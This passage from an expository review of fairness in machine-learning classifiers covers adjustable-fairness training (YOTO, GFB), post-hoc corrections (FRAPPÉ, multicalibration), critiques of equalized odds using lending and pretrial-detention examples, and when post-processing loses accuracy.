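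$$\text{prediction loss of } h(x,\lambda) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{gap of } h(\cdot,\lambda),$$

with a smooth version of the gap. A small auxiliary network turns $\lambda$ into a multiplier and an offset for each of the main network's internal features. A higher $\lambda$ can therefore turn down a feature that widens the gap. After training, the operator enters a value of $\lambda$ and gets roughly the classifier that training with that weight alone would have produced.

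Taufiq and colleagues tested this on income records, reoffending records, photographs of faces and online comments, measuring fairness by demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Training one YOTO network took about 105 minutes. Training 40 separate networks to trace the same trade-off curve gave similar results but took about 100 minutes per network, or nearly three days in total. YOTO also took less time than a post-processing method that needed 95 minutes for the base model and 10 more for each setting. But that method was slow compared with FairBayes, whose search takes a fraction of a second.

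Taufiq and colleagues also use the network to estimate the smallest possible gap at each level of accuracy, with a margin of error calculated from records held back from training. At 95% confidence, their simplest formula gives a margin for accuracy of 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 such records and 1.4 points with 10,000. These estimates could help an organization decide how large a gap to tolerate. For demographic parity on the face data, the gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%, while on the income and reoffending data it rose gradually. Taufiq and colleagues conclude that using the same tolerance for every dataset makes little sense.

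They also used the estimates to evaluate other methods. About 21% of the reductions algorithm's results and 35% of the post-processing method's results had gaps above the estimated range. None of YOTO's did, but the ranges came from the YOTO network, so this is weak evidence of its quality.

One network can match many separate ones only if it is large enough, which is hard to check. According to Sakata and Fukuchi, the network in the original YOTO experiments typically had to be about twice as wide as a network trained for one setting, so every later decision takes more computation. As with any fixed penalty, the operator has to search for the weight that gives the desired gap, and some gaps may be impossible to achieve. The organization has to choose the groups and the fairness rule before training and needs group labels for the training records, but the finished network can decide without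 knowing a person's group.

### Shaping the scores for later adjustment

Sakata and Fukuchi keep the FairBayes search and change the scores it works on. Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), targets demographic parity between two groups and counts both kinds of error equally. Under exact parity, the group with the higher approval rate has a threshold above 0.5 and the other group has one below it. These are the strictest thresholds. As the tolerance $\delta$ loosens, both thresholds move back toward 0.5 and accuracy rises:

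$$\text{Acc}(\delta) = \text{Acc}(0) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|2r-1|\cdot \mathbf{1}\{r \text{ lies between } \kappa_A(\delta) \text{ and } \kappa_A(0)\}\bigr].$$

Here $r$ is a person's score, $\kappa_A(\delta)$ is the threshold for the person's group at tolerance $\delta$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term covers the people whose decisions change. Someone with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of repaying, so approving them instead of refusing them raises the chance of a correct decision from 30% to 70%. The gain is 0.4, which equals $|2 \times 0.7 - 1|$. For someone with a score of 0.55, the gain is 0.1.

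Loosening the tolerance therefore helps most when the affected scores cluster near the strictest threshold. Suppose that threshold is 0.7 for one group, and 100 people in that group have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. Approving all of them adds 20 correct decisions on average. If they all scored 0.69, approving them would widen the gap by the same amount but add 38 correct decisions.

With clustered scores, the lender refuses all 100 people under exact parity and is right about only 31 of them, compared with 40 when the scores are spread out. Clustering alone makes accuracy recover faster but does not make the strictest rule more accurate, so the training also has to reward accurate prediction.

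GFB divides the network into two parts. The first turns a person's features into a set of internal features, and the second, called the head, turns those into a score. Training works on two levels. On the inner level, the head fits the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. On the outer level, the first part minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{distance} + \lambda\cdot\text{prediction loss}.$$

The distance term averages how far scores lie from their group's strictest threshold, measured in log-odds, $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. It counts only scores between 0.5 and that threshold, because loosening the tolerance can change only those people's decisions. Since the head always fits the outcomes, the first part can't produce clusters just by distorting the scores. It has to find internal features that make accurate scores cluster.

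The strictest thresholds move whenever the scores change, so the algorithm recalculates them throughout training. It also needs to know how they respond to each score. To get usable gradients, Sakata and Fukuchi replace the gap with a smooth version $\phi(Z,t)$, where $Z$ lists the scores in log-odds and $t$ is the single number that sets both thresholds. Keeping $\phi$ at zero then requires

$$\nabla t(Z) = -\frac{\nabla_Z\,\phi(Z,t)}{\partial \phi(Z,t)/\partial t}.$$

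If raising one person's score by one unit widens the gap by 0.002, and raising $t$ by one unit narrows it by 2, then $t$ has to rise by 0.001 to compensate. An existing algorithm, MA-SOBA, uses these gradients to update both levels together. Its proof of convergence assumes that the inner problem is bowl-shaped, which is generally not true for neural networks. Sakata and Fukuchi suggest that it may be enough for the problem to have this shape near a local minimum.

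The tests of GFB used four datasets. Two contain photographs of faces. The task in CelebA was to predict whether people had labeled a face "attractive", and in UTKFace it was to predict whether the person was at least 30. The other two were the Adult income data and the COMPAS reoffending data. The groups compared were men and women, except in COMPAS, where they were white defendants and everyone else. GFB, FairBayes and YOTO each used one trained model for all ten settings, while two in-training methods, FairBiNN and EPO, trained a new network for each setting.

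Sakata and Fukuchi plotted each method's accuracy against its gap and measured two areas. The standard area lies between the worst corner of the plot and the method's best settings, so larger is better. The inverted area lies between the best corner and the method's poor settings, so smaller is better. Each entry below gives the standard area, then the inverted area, both averaged over five runs.

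| Dataset | GFB | FairBayes | YOTO | FairBiNN | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.820, 0.227 | 0.726, 0.262 | 0.607, 0.322 | 0.692, 0.383 | 0.773, 0.456 |
| UTKFace | 0.858, 0.101 | 0.820, 0.156 | 0.748, 0.156 | 0.888, 0.258 | 0.846, 0.444 |
| Adult | 0.801, 0.251 | 0.785, 0.253 | 0.649, 0.431 | 0.755, 0.351 | 0.724, 0.480 |
| COMPAS | 0.816, 0.140 | 0.760, 0.172 | 0.644, 0.366 | 0.841, 0.216 | 0.819, 0.221 |

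On average, GFB beat the other two adjustable methods on both measures for every dataset. FairBiNN had a larger standard area than GFB on UTKFace and COMPAS, and EPO had a slightly larger one on COMPAS. FairBiNN also reached smaller gaps than GFB on UTKFace and COMPAS, so an organization that already knows it wants a very small gap might do better to train for it. GFB had the smallest average inverted area on all four datasets, which should matter more to an organization that expects to change its tolerance often and can't risk settings that work badly.

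Some of the differences are slight. On Adult, GFB's average inverted area was only 0.0015 smaller than that of FairBayes, which did better in some runs. In the median run on COMPAS, GFB's standard area was 0.002 better than FairBayes's. In the median run on CelebA, YOTO had the smaller inverted area, although its average was worse. YOTO did much worse here than in the tests by Taufiq and colleagues, perhaps because the networks were too small for it.

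GFB took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long to train as FairBayes. On CelebA, GFB trained in about 50 minutes and FairBayes in about 30. Changing GFB's tolerance afterward took about a twentieth of a second, while FairBiNN needed about 37 minutes for every new setting, so GFB took less time overall for two or more settings.

The method handles only two groups and two outcomes, requires knowing each person's group to choose the threshold, and doesn't cover equalized odds. The theory extends to equal opportunity, but the experiments tested only demographic parity. Each fairness rule has its own strictest thresholds, so after a change of rule, the scores would generally cluster in the wrong place, and the organization would have to retrain the model to get the benefit back.

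### A correction added to a fixed model

An organization that can't predict the rule can leave it out of the main model and train a small correction later. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, write the adjusted model as

$$f_\text{fair}(x) = f_\text{base}(x) + T(x),$$

where $f_\text{base}$ is the existing model and $T$ is the correction. For classification, they add the correction to the log-odds. If the base model gives an applicant a score of 0.6, the log-odds are 0.41. A correction of −0.5 lowers them to −0.09, which is a score of about 0.48.

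Training chooses $T$ to keep the new predictions close to the old ones while reducing a fairness penalty. For some models, this is equivalent to training with the penalty from the start. Suppose the base model is the best linear regression for the data. Any other linear model has a higher squared error, and the increase is exactly the average squared difference between its predictions and the base model's. Keeping predictions close to the base model's is therefore equivalent to keeping squared error low. Ţifrea and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a family of linear models that includes logistic regression, with any fairness penalty and any weight on it. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in their experiments a linear correction to a three-layer network gave trade-offs similar to those from in-training methods.

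Unlike the derived predictors of the 2016 method, which use only the score and group, $T$ uses a person's features and doesn't need the group at decision time. On the Adult data, among people of the same sex, the correction varied with marital status and family relationship, which also help predict income. With random forests as base models, FRAPPÉ cut the equalized-odds gap by 32% to 53% compared with a strong earlier post-processing method, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%.

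FRAPPÉ took 11.7 minutes to produce the full set of trade-offs on Adult with one fairness penalty and 14.8 with another, including the time to train the base model. The corresponding in-training methods took 85.4 and 113.4 minutes. FRAPPÉ also did better when few records listed the person's sex. Its base model can still learn from every record, and only the correction depends on the few with group labels. The ordinary in-training method tended to overfit those few and had trouble beating a rule that approved a random share of people regardless of their scores.

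The organization can choose the groups and the fairness rule after it trains the base model. But it must retrain $T$ whenever the rule, the groups or the trade-off changes. Retraining requires some records with group labels and, for rules about error rates, recorded outcomes. With FRAPPÉ, retraining takes much less computation, but the method doesn't meet Sakata and Fukuchi's standard of post-hoc controllability.

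### Scores that are accurate for many overlapping groups

A multicalibrated score is calibrated within many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. Formally, for every group $c$ in a chosen collection,

$$\sum_v \Pr(R=v,\ x\in c)\,\bigl|\,v-\Pr(Y=1\mid R=v,\ x\in c)\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

Among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% of the women should repay, as should about 70% of those over 60 and of any other group in the collection.

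Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, showed that a multicalibrated score can be used with many fairness rules. Their collection of groups includes the protected groups and the set of people each model in a chosen class of rival models would approve. With an ordinary score, a rival trained under one of those rules could do better by using differences in repayment among people with the same score. If that rival is in the chosen class, a multicalibrated score has to be right on average among the people the rival approves, which removes most of the rival's advantage.

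Under such technical conditions, the adjusted score makes at most $5\alpha + 4\sqrt{\alpha}$ more errors per person than the best fair model in the class. This guarantee is loose, because even with $\alpha = 0.0001$ it allows about four extra errors per hundred people.

Overlapping groups would normally make the adjustment complicated. With 20 groups there can be more than a million combinations of memberships, and a separate threshold for each would be impractical. Globus-Harris and colleagues showed that one number $\lambda_g$ per group is enough. For a limit on differences in false positive rates, with both kinds of error counting equally, the threshold for a person is normally

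$$\frac{1+s}{2+s}, \qquad s=\sum_g \lambda_g\,(\mathbf{1}\{x\in g\}-\beta_g),$$

where $\beta_g$ is group $g$'s share of all the true negatives. Suppose women make up half of the true negatives and people over 60 make up a fifth, and the numbers are 0.4 for women and −0.5 for people over 60. These two numbers give four thresholds:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or younger | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Over 60 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

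The algorithm that finds the numbers resembles the reductions algorithm, but in each round it only recalculates thresholds instead of training a new classifier. It uses the scores in place of recorded outcomes. Training the multicalibrated score takes about as much data and computing as solving a single constrained training problem. The organization has to choose the groups and the class of rival models before that training, and it needs to know people's group memberships when it makes decisions about them. After training, it can tighten, loosen or replace the fairness rule without returning to the labeled data.

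Small groups get weaker protection because the rule multiplies each group's gap by the share of the population that is in the group and has a negative outcome. If that share is 5% and the limit is 0.01, the group's false positive rate can still be 20 percentage points from the average. In a test on Pennsylvania census data with overlapping groups defined by race and gender, the adjusted classifier had an error rate of 19.9% and a largest violation of 0.0098, just inside the limit. Globus-Harris and colleagues used an ordinary score that was not multicalibrated, so the test shows that the adjustment works but not how much multicalibration adds.

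Globus-Harris and colleagues minimize only the number of errors, so a change in the cost ratio calls for a more general result. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (2022) covers more objectives, along with constraints such as demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. An omnipredictor is a predictor that one can post-process to do well under many losses. But according to Globus-Harris and colleagues, this approach has to treat every combination of overlapping groups separately, so the work it requires grows exponentially with the number of groups.

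Training such predictors may come to require less data and computing. *Panprediction* (2025) describes recent work that reduces both by avoiding full calibration. The newest constructions still rely on some form of accuracy across many groups, and *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) examines whether they have to.

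## The case against setting decisions to equalize error rates

Some critics think bringing groups' rates closer together is the wrong aim, whichever method an organization uses. Most of their objections concern equalized odds, but some apply to any rule that compares rates.

### One threshold for everyone

To satisfy equalized odds, the first lender refuses about 67 people in group $a$ who have a 90% chance of repaying and approves about 100 people in group $b$ who have a 50% chance. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, object to trade-offs like this and see a strong case for holding everyone to the same standard of risk. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes measuring how far a classifier departs from that standard by comparing its decisions with those of a single threshold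 on people's true probabilities. If the first lender's scores are the true probabilities, about 167 of its 2,000 decisions (8%) differ from those of a single threshold.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Let $p$ be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let $c$ be the cost of detaining one person, as a fraction of the benefit of preventing one such crime. Each detention is then worth $p - c$ on average, so the court should detain everyone whose risk is above $c$ and nobody else. A fairness rule that requires separate thresholds makes the court detain some people in one group while it releases riskier people in another. Detaining the riskier people instead would prevent more crime with the same number of people in jail.

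To estimate how much worse each policy does than a single threshold, the researchers used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained their own risk model without race as an input and set every policy to detain 30% of defendants.

| Rule | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
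| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The paper did not test equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates as well as equal false positive rates. With the same scores, adding that requirement could not have led to a smaller loss than equal false positive rates alone.

A drawback of the single threshold was that it detained 40% of black defendants but only 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime over the following two years, it detained 32% of the black defendants and 14% of the white ones.

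Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a single threshold can be best for each group considered separately, because many harms and benefits stay within a community. For example, most victims of violent crime know the offender, and borrowers who default pay the fees and damage their own credit.

This case depends on the scores being close to the true risk. If police arrest black people more often than white people for the same offense, a model trained on arrests will understate the risk that white people pose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the problem is smaller for violent crime, where arrests match victims' reports fairly well. They also describe an official who favors white defendants by ignoring information about them, much as the bank scored applicants only by neighborhood. Suppose 20% of each group would reoffend. The official sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%,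 but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. A threshold of 30% then detains only black people, although the scores are calibrated. Comparing false positive rates would reveal the difference, so even someone who favors a single threshold has reason to check error rates.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept some exceptions to the single threshold. For example, detaining a child's only caretaker does more harm than detaining someone else, and a university may want a diverse class as well as strong individual students. They also suggest reducing wrongful detention while keeping one threshold for everybody, by using better data, raising the threshold, or replacing jail with community supervision.

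### The conflict with calibration

COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, set off the best-known dispute about error rates. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

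Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the second finding makes a difference in error rates unavoidable. Here the positive outcome is reoffending, and $\text{PPV}$ (positive predictive value) is the share of people rated high risk who go on to reoffend. In any group with base rate $p$,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

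In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in both groups, 65% of the people rated high risk reoffend, and the tool correctly identifies 60% of those who will reoffend. The false positive rate is then 34% for black defendants and 21% for white defendants. As long as the base rates differ and the tool produces false positives, equalizing the false positive rates will make at least one of the other two rates differ between the groups.

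*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* gives a short proof for scores. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people with the positive outcome, which is 600 out of 1,000 in the first lender's group $a$ and 400 in group $b$. Let $x$ be the average score of defaulters and $y$ the average score of repayers. If both groups had the same $x$ and $y$, then

$$0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4.$$

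Adding the equations gives $x + y = 1$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $y - x = 1$. The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. The lender's averages are 0.245 for defaulters and 0.837 for repayers in group $a$, and 0.19 and 0.715 in group $b$. A score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

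The conflict matters to people who rely on the decisions. Before any adjustment, 90% of the first lender's approved borrowers in each group repay. Under equalized odds, the repayment rate stays at 90% in group $a$ but falls to 80% in group $b$, so an investor who buys the loans has a reason to prefer borrowers from group $a$. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about judges, who would have an incentive to consider race when interpreting an uncalibrated risk estimate.

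Post-processing leaves the calibrated score unchanged, so the lender could show that score to investors and adjust only its own approvals. This helps less in court, where the judge uses the score to make the decision. The proofs also don't establish which condition to give up. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes researchers who loosen or reformulate the conditions, and others who prioritize some of them.

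### Calibrated equalized odds

Pleiss and colleagues looked for a compromise that keeps the scores calibrated and equalizes one kind of error, measured by average scores. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people with the negative outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is the average difference between 1 and the scores of people with the positive outcome. An organization can equalize either rate, or one weighted sum of the two.

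Their algorithm leaves the worse-predicted group alone. In the better-predicted group, it replaces the scores of randomly chosen people with the group's base rate. This keeps the group calibrated but makes its scores less informative. The share of people who lose their own score is

$$\alpha = \frac{g_\text{worse} - g_\text{better}}{g_\text{base} - g_\text{better}},$$

where $g_\text{worse}$ and $g_\text{better}$ are the two groups' error measures, and $g_\text{base}$ is what the better-predicted group's measure would be if everyone in it received the base rate.

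Suppose the first lender wants to equalize the generalized false negative rate, which is 0.285 in group $b$ and 0.163 in group $a$. If everyone in group $a$ had a score of 0.6, the rate there would be 0.4. The formula gives $\alpha = 0.51$, so just over half of group $a$ have their scores replaced with 0.6. This makes the other kind of error much less equal, because the average score of defaulters rises from 0.245 to 0.43 in group $a$ but stays at 0.19 in group $b$.

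It also doesn't equalize the lender's decisions. With a threshold of 0.8, nobody whose score becomes 0.6 gets a loan, so the true positive rate in group $a$ falls from 90% to about 44%, well below the 67.5% in group $b$.

Pleiss and colleagues studied a compromise that keeps scores calibrated and equalizes one error measure across groups. They proved that no calibrated alternative has fewer errors, assuming the original scores cannot be improved. They also proved that a calibrated score cannot equalize two different error measures when base rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. In their tests, the compromise did little harm when predicting heart disease for middle-aged people and seniors. For income, it equalized the generalized false negative rates of men and women but widened the gap in false positives. It was impossible for COMPAS because it required scores for white defendants that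 were worse than giving each of them the group's base rate. The researchers conclude that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

### Leveling down

Equalized odds can make a well-predicted group worse off while doing little for anyone else, which philosophers call leveling down. As Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, it holds every group to the error rates achievable for the worst-predicted group. The second lender turned away 280 more people in group A who would have repaid, and made only 40 more loans to such people in group B. It also lent to 90 more people in group B who defaulted, which may have harmed them. Adding constraints during training can't avoid this problem if the lender already has the ideal score.

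Hardt and colleagues defend the severity because it gives the decision maker an incentive to collect better data. Pleiss and colleagues also see better predictions for black defendants as the most meaningful way to improve COMPAS. But the incentive works only if better data exist and collecting them costs less than the alternatives. A lender may find it cheaper to stop lending, as both fictional lenders do at higher cost ratios. Cotter and colleagues instead recommend a minimum accuracy for each group, which a lender could meet without deliberately making its good predictions worse.

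### Decisions by lot

Under exact equalized odds, the first lender decides 750 of its 2,000 applications at random, so two applicants with identical records can get different answers.

In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) also object to how the 2016 method distributes these chances. In their credit-score example, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, but no white applicant can get that chance and no black applicant has a 50% chance.

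Their remedy replaces the fixed chance of a loan between the two thresholds with a curve that rises smoothly with the score. They limit its steepness so that a small difference in score can't produce a large difference in the chance of a loan. In tests on credit scores and on COMPAS, they report that this treated similar people more alike while preserving accuracy and equalized odds. Many decisions are still left to chance.

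Applying the fairness rule during training doesn't necessarily remove random decisions. The reductions algorithm also produces a randomized classifier, so when its component classifiers disagree about someone, that person's outcome depends on chance. But the results of Cotter and colleagues suggest that a single model can often replace such a mixture.

A rule that equalizes only one rate seldom requires random decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, if few people share any given score, a fixed score threshold for each group is best for demographic parity and for equal false positive rates. For false positive rates, this holds even if the rule allows some difference between groups.

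Suppose a court detains ten people who each have a 20% risk of committing a violent crime, and releases many people from the same group who have a 60% risk. If the court releases the ten, it frees eight people who would commit no such crime. It can then detain 20 of the riskier people, of whom eight would also commit no such crime. The false positive rate stays the same, but the detentions prevent about 12 crimes instead of two. A lottery that sometimes detains lower-risk people ahead of higher-risk ones therefore prevents fewer crimes than the court could prevent at the same false positive rate. Under equalized odds, the court can't freely make this swap, because it would also change the true positive rate.

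A small tolerance can remove the need for a lottery under equalized odds too, as in Cruz and Hardt's example with a tolerance of 0.05. That tolerance isn't enough for the first lender, whose most profitable rule still treats people with the same score differently. More detailed records could separate some of those people by risk.

### The same rates from different causes

Hardt and colleagues proved a limit on their own approach. They constructed two hypothetical populations in which scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistical relationships, but for different reasons.

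In the first population, group membership $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and affects whether people repay. About 88% of the first group and 12% of the second do so. Repayers and defaulters differ in their financial activity $X_2$, which averages $+1$ for repayers and $-1$ for defaulters in either group. The most accurate score is

$$R^* = A + X_2,$$

and the chance of repayment is $1/(1+e^{-2R^*})$. This score amounts to profiling. To get a score of 0.5, which means a 73% chance of repayment, someone in the first group needs financial activity of only $-0.5$, while someone in the second needs $1.5$. Using $X_2$ alone would satisfy equalized odds and stop the profiling.

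In the second population, group membership affects wealth $X_3$, and only wealth affects repayment, so the most accurate score is $R^* = X_3$. Two people with a wealth of 0.5 both have a 73% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to use $X_3 - A$, which lowers the score to $-0.5$ for a person in group $A = 1$ and raises it to $1.5$ for a person in group $A = -1$. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

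The outcomes, groups, accurate scores and equalized-odds scores have the same joint distribution in both populations, so no test based on them can show whether equalized odds would stop profiling or treat equally wealthy people differently. Knowing the features' values doesn't help either, unless someone also knows what the features mean or what causes them.

The proof is an equally strong argument against relying on calibration. The accurate score is calibrated in both populations, yet applying a single threshold to it would allow the profiling in the first population. Hardt and colleagues present the result as a limit on every test of this kind. A gap in error rates can be a reason to investigate, but finding its cause requires knowledge from outside the data, such as how a group came to have less wealth.

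### Reforming the institution

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, of which the classifier is only a part. Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who proposed equalized odds, wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with Narayanan and Solon Barocas. In it, they treat unequal error rates as a possible sign of discrimination but advise against using equal rates as a constraint.

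Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if its error rates were equal. Courts would still jail people for crimes they had not committed, and defendants might still be unable to challenge their scores. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson surveyed people on whether they would rather be the victim of a crime or spend various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, thresholds at the usual levels would be unacceptable whether courts used one for everyone or a separate one for each group.

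Equal error rates in a tool's output don't guarantee equal treatment by the people who use it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Within the same county, both groups saw similar increases in release. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities. Adjusting the scores to equalize their error rates would not have directly addressed this difference between judges.

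Narayanan objects that audits of hiring software look for bias without establishing that the software works. Reporters found that one video-interview tool scored a candidate much higher when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same recording. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because employers use the software to avoid facing an already broken hiring process.

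Proposed remedies include appeals, research on how officials use scores, and spending money to reach more people rather than to improve predictions. Narayanan also thinks the public should decide how large a gap to accept, because no technical argument can settle how much a company must do to make up for past injustice.

Fixing or withdrawing the algorithm has sometimes helped. Narayanan lists Facebook's changes to its advertising system, Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener, and changes by British police to a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods. Narayanan also concedes that it is hard to test whether small fixes delay larger reforms. A lender that must meet a new fairness rule next month still has to set its thresholds, even if its whole approach to lending needs reform.

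One part of Narayanan's argument even favors models that are easy to adjust. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract, but discover their priorities by choosing between specific policies. Narayanan suggests that officials may likewise have to settle their goals while they build and evaluate a model. An adjustable model would let them see who gains and loses under several settings before they choose one.

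## Does adjusting afterwards cost accuracy?

Post-processing can be as accurate as training under the fairness rule, or it can make a good model no more accurate than a coin toss. The result depends mostly on how much information the model's output gives about people within each group. Hardt and colleagues proved that an ideal score gives enough information to avoid any loss of accuracy compared with training under the rule. Real models fall short of that ideal in different ways, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

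### A useful feature that the model ignores

Woodworth and colleagues constructed the best-known failure. Their example has a group $A$, a single feature $X$ and an outcome $Y$, each equal to 0 or 1, and half of all people have the positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the feature matches it with probability $1-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these figures are 90% and 80%. For 1,000 loan applicants, the numbers look like this:

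| Group | Feature | Applicants | of whom repay | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 370 | 360 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 130 | 90 | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 130 | 40 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 370 | 10 | 3% |

Suppose a lender trains a model that outputs only yes or no to minimize errors. The best such model approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0, which makes 100 errors. Using the feature can't reduce that number, because people in group 1 usually repay even if they lack it, and people in group 0 usually default even if they have it. The model therefore doesn't use the feature.

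Under equalized-odds post-processing, the lender can only approve the same random share of both groups. On the graph of false and true positive rates, group 1 is at $(1,1)$ and group 0 is at $(0,0)$, so each group's parallelogram collapses into the diagonal. The error rate is 50% whatever share the lender picks. Letting the groups' rates differ by up to five percentage points lowers it only to 48%.

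Yet a fair rule with an error rate of only 20% exists. If the lender approves exactly the people who have the feature, it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. Training under the constraint could find this rule. The gap between its accuracy and the corrected model's grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the feature alone is wrong in 2% of cases, and the corrected model is still no better than chance.

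Post-processing can match the 20% error rate of constrained training on the same data if the lender trains a score. An accurate score gives the four kinds of applicant about 0.97, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.03. The lender can then set a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, which approves exactly the people with the feature, without a lottery.

Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 guarantee holds for a model with no limits on its form if training minimizes squared error or any other strictly convex loss. These losses depend on how accurate the predicted probability is, not only on whether it falls on the right side of the threshold. The logarithmic loss used in logistic regression and most neural classifiers also qualifies, but the hinge loss used in support vector machines does not. In the example, the best score under the hinge loss is the yes-or-no answer written as $+1$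 or $-1$, so correcting it fails in the same way. A lender that buys yes-or-no decisions from a vendor should therefore ask for the underlying probabilities before adjusting the decisions.

### When the model is too simple

Even a probability score can fail if the lender restricts the kind of model that produces it. Suppose the model can use only one input. A score based on the group would be 0.9 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 0, with an average squared error of 0.09. A score based on the feature would be 0.8 or 0.2, with an average squared error of 0.16. Training therefore selects the group-based score, which has the lower error. Everyone in a group then has the same score, so no threshold can separate them and the lender must again choose among them at random.

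Woodworth and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models with a cap on the total size of their weights, a common way to prevent overfitting. In both cases the fairness rule changes which inputs are worth using, so if a model can use only a few, they should be chosen with the rule in mind.

These examples show that post-processing can fail to reach the best accuracy under equalized odds with yes-or-no outputs, with some losses and with restricted models. Other researchers sometimes read more into them. Sakata and Fukuchi, for instance, cite them as showing that post-processing cannot reach the best accuracy. A model restricted to one input is an extreme case. A short scorecard or a shallow decision tree carries some of the same risk, while a large ensemble of trees can use every input that helps. Still, some loss of accuracy is always possible because, as Woodworth and colleagues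 point out, no one can learn the ideal score from a finite sample.

### What a score leaves out

A more general proof comes from Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*. They compared a classifier trained under equalized odds on all the features with one that post-processes an accurate model's yes-or-no answers. Let $\beta^{(\hat y)}_{a,y}$ be the share of people whom the final rule approves, among those in group $a$ with true outcome $y$ to whom the original model gave the answer $\hat y$. Post-processing is equivalent to training with an extra set of constraints:

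$$\beta^{(\hat y)}_{a,0} = \beta^{(\hat y)}_{a,1} \quad \text{for every group } a \text{ and answer } \hat y.$$

Among people in the same group whom the model accepted, the new rule has no way to separate repayers from defaulters, so it must give both the same chance of approval. A classifier trained on all the features doesn't have this restriction. In group 1 of the example, using the feature means approving 80% of the accepted repayers and 20% of the accepted defaulters. Since extra constraints can never improve the best result, training on all the features does at least as well as post-processing, and often better.

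The two proofs start from different outputs, so this does not contradict the 2016 theorem, though it seems to. Tang and Zhang post-process an answer and a group, while Hardt and colleagues post-process an ideal score and a group. If the answer $\hat y$ in the constraint is replaced with an ideal score, the constraint no longer reduces accuracy. The score already contains all the information the features carry about repayment, so even a classifier trained on every feature satisfies the constraint.

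Real scores lie between these two cases. The possible loss depends on how well the features predict repayment among people in the same group with the same score. A lender can check this by training a second model on the score, the group and all the features. If the second model predicts new outcomes no better than the score and group alone, the lender probably has little to gain from constrained training. If it predicts better, the lender can use its output as a new score and adjust that.

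*Fairness vs Performance* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion for rules that concern a single fairness measure. It proves that the best trade-offs all come from group-specific thresholds on the true probability of the outcome. Any method that can produce such thresholds should therefore tend toward the same decisions, whether it works before, during or after training. Some of these optimal rules are unattractive because they approve people below a threshold instead of above it. Constrained training can also arrive at such a rule, and according to the paper, it may be hard to notice in a complicated model.

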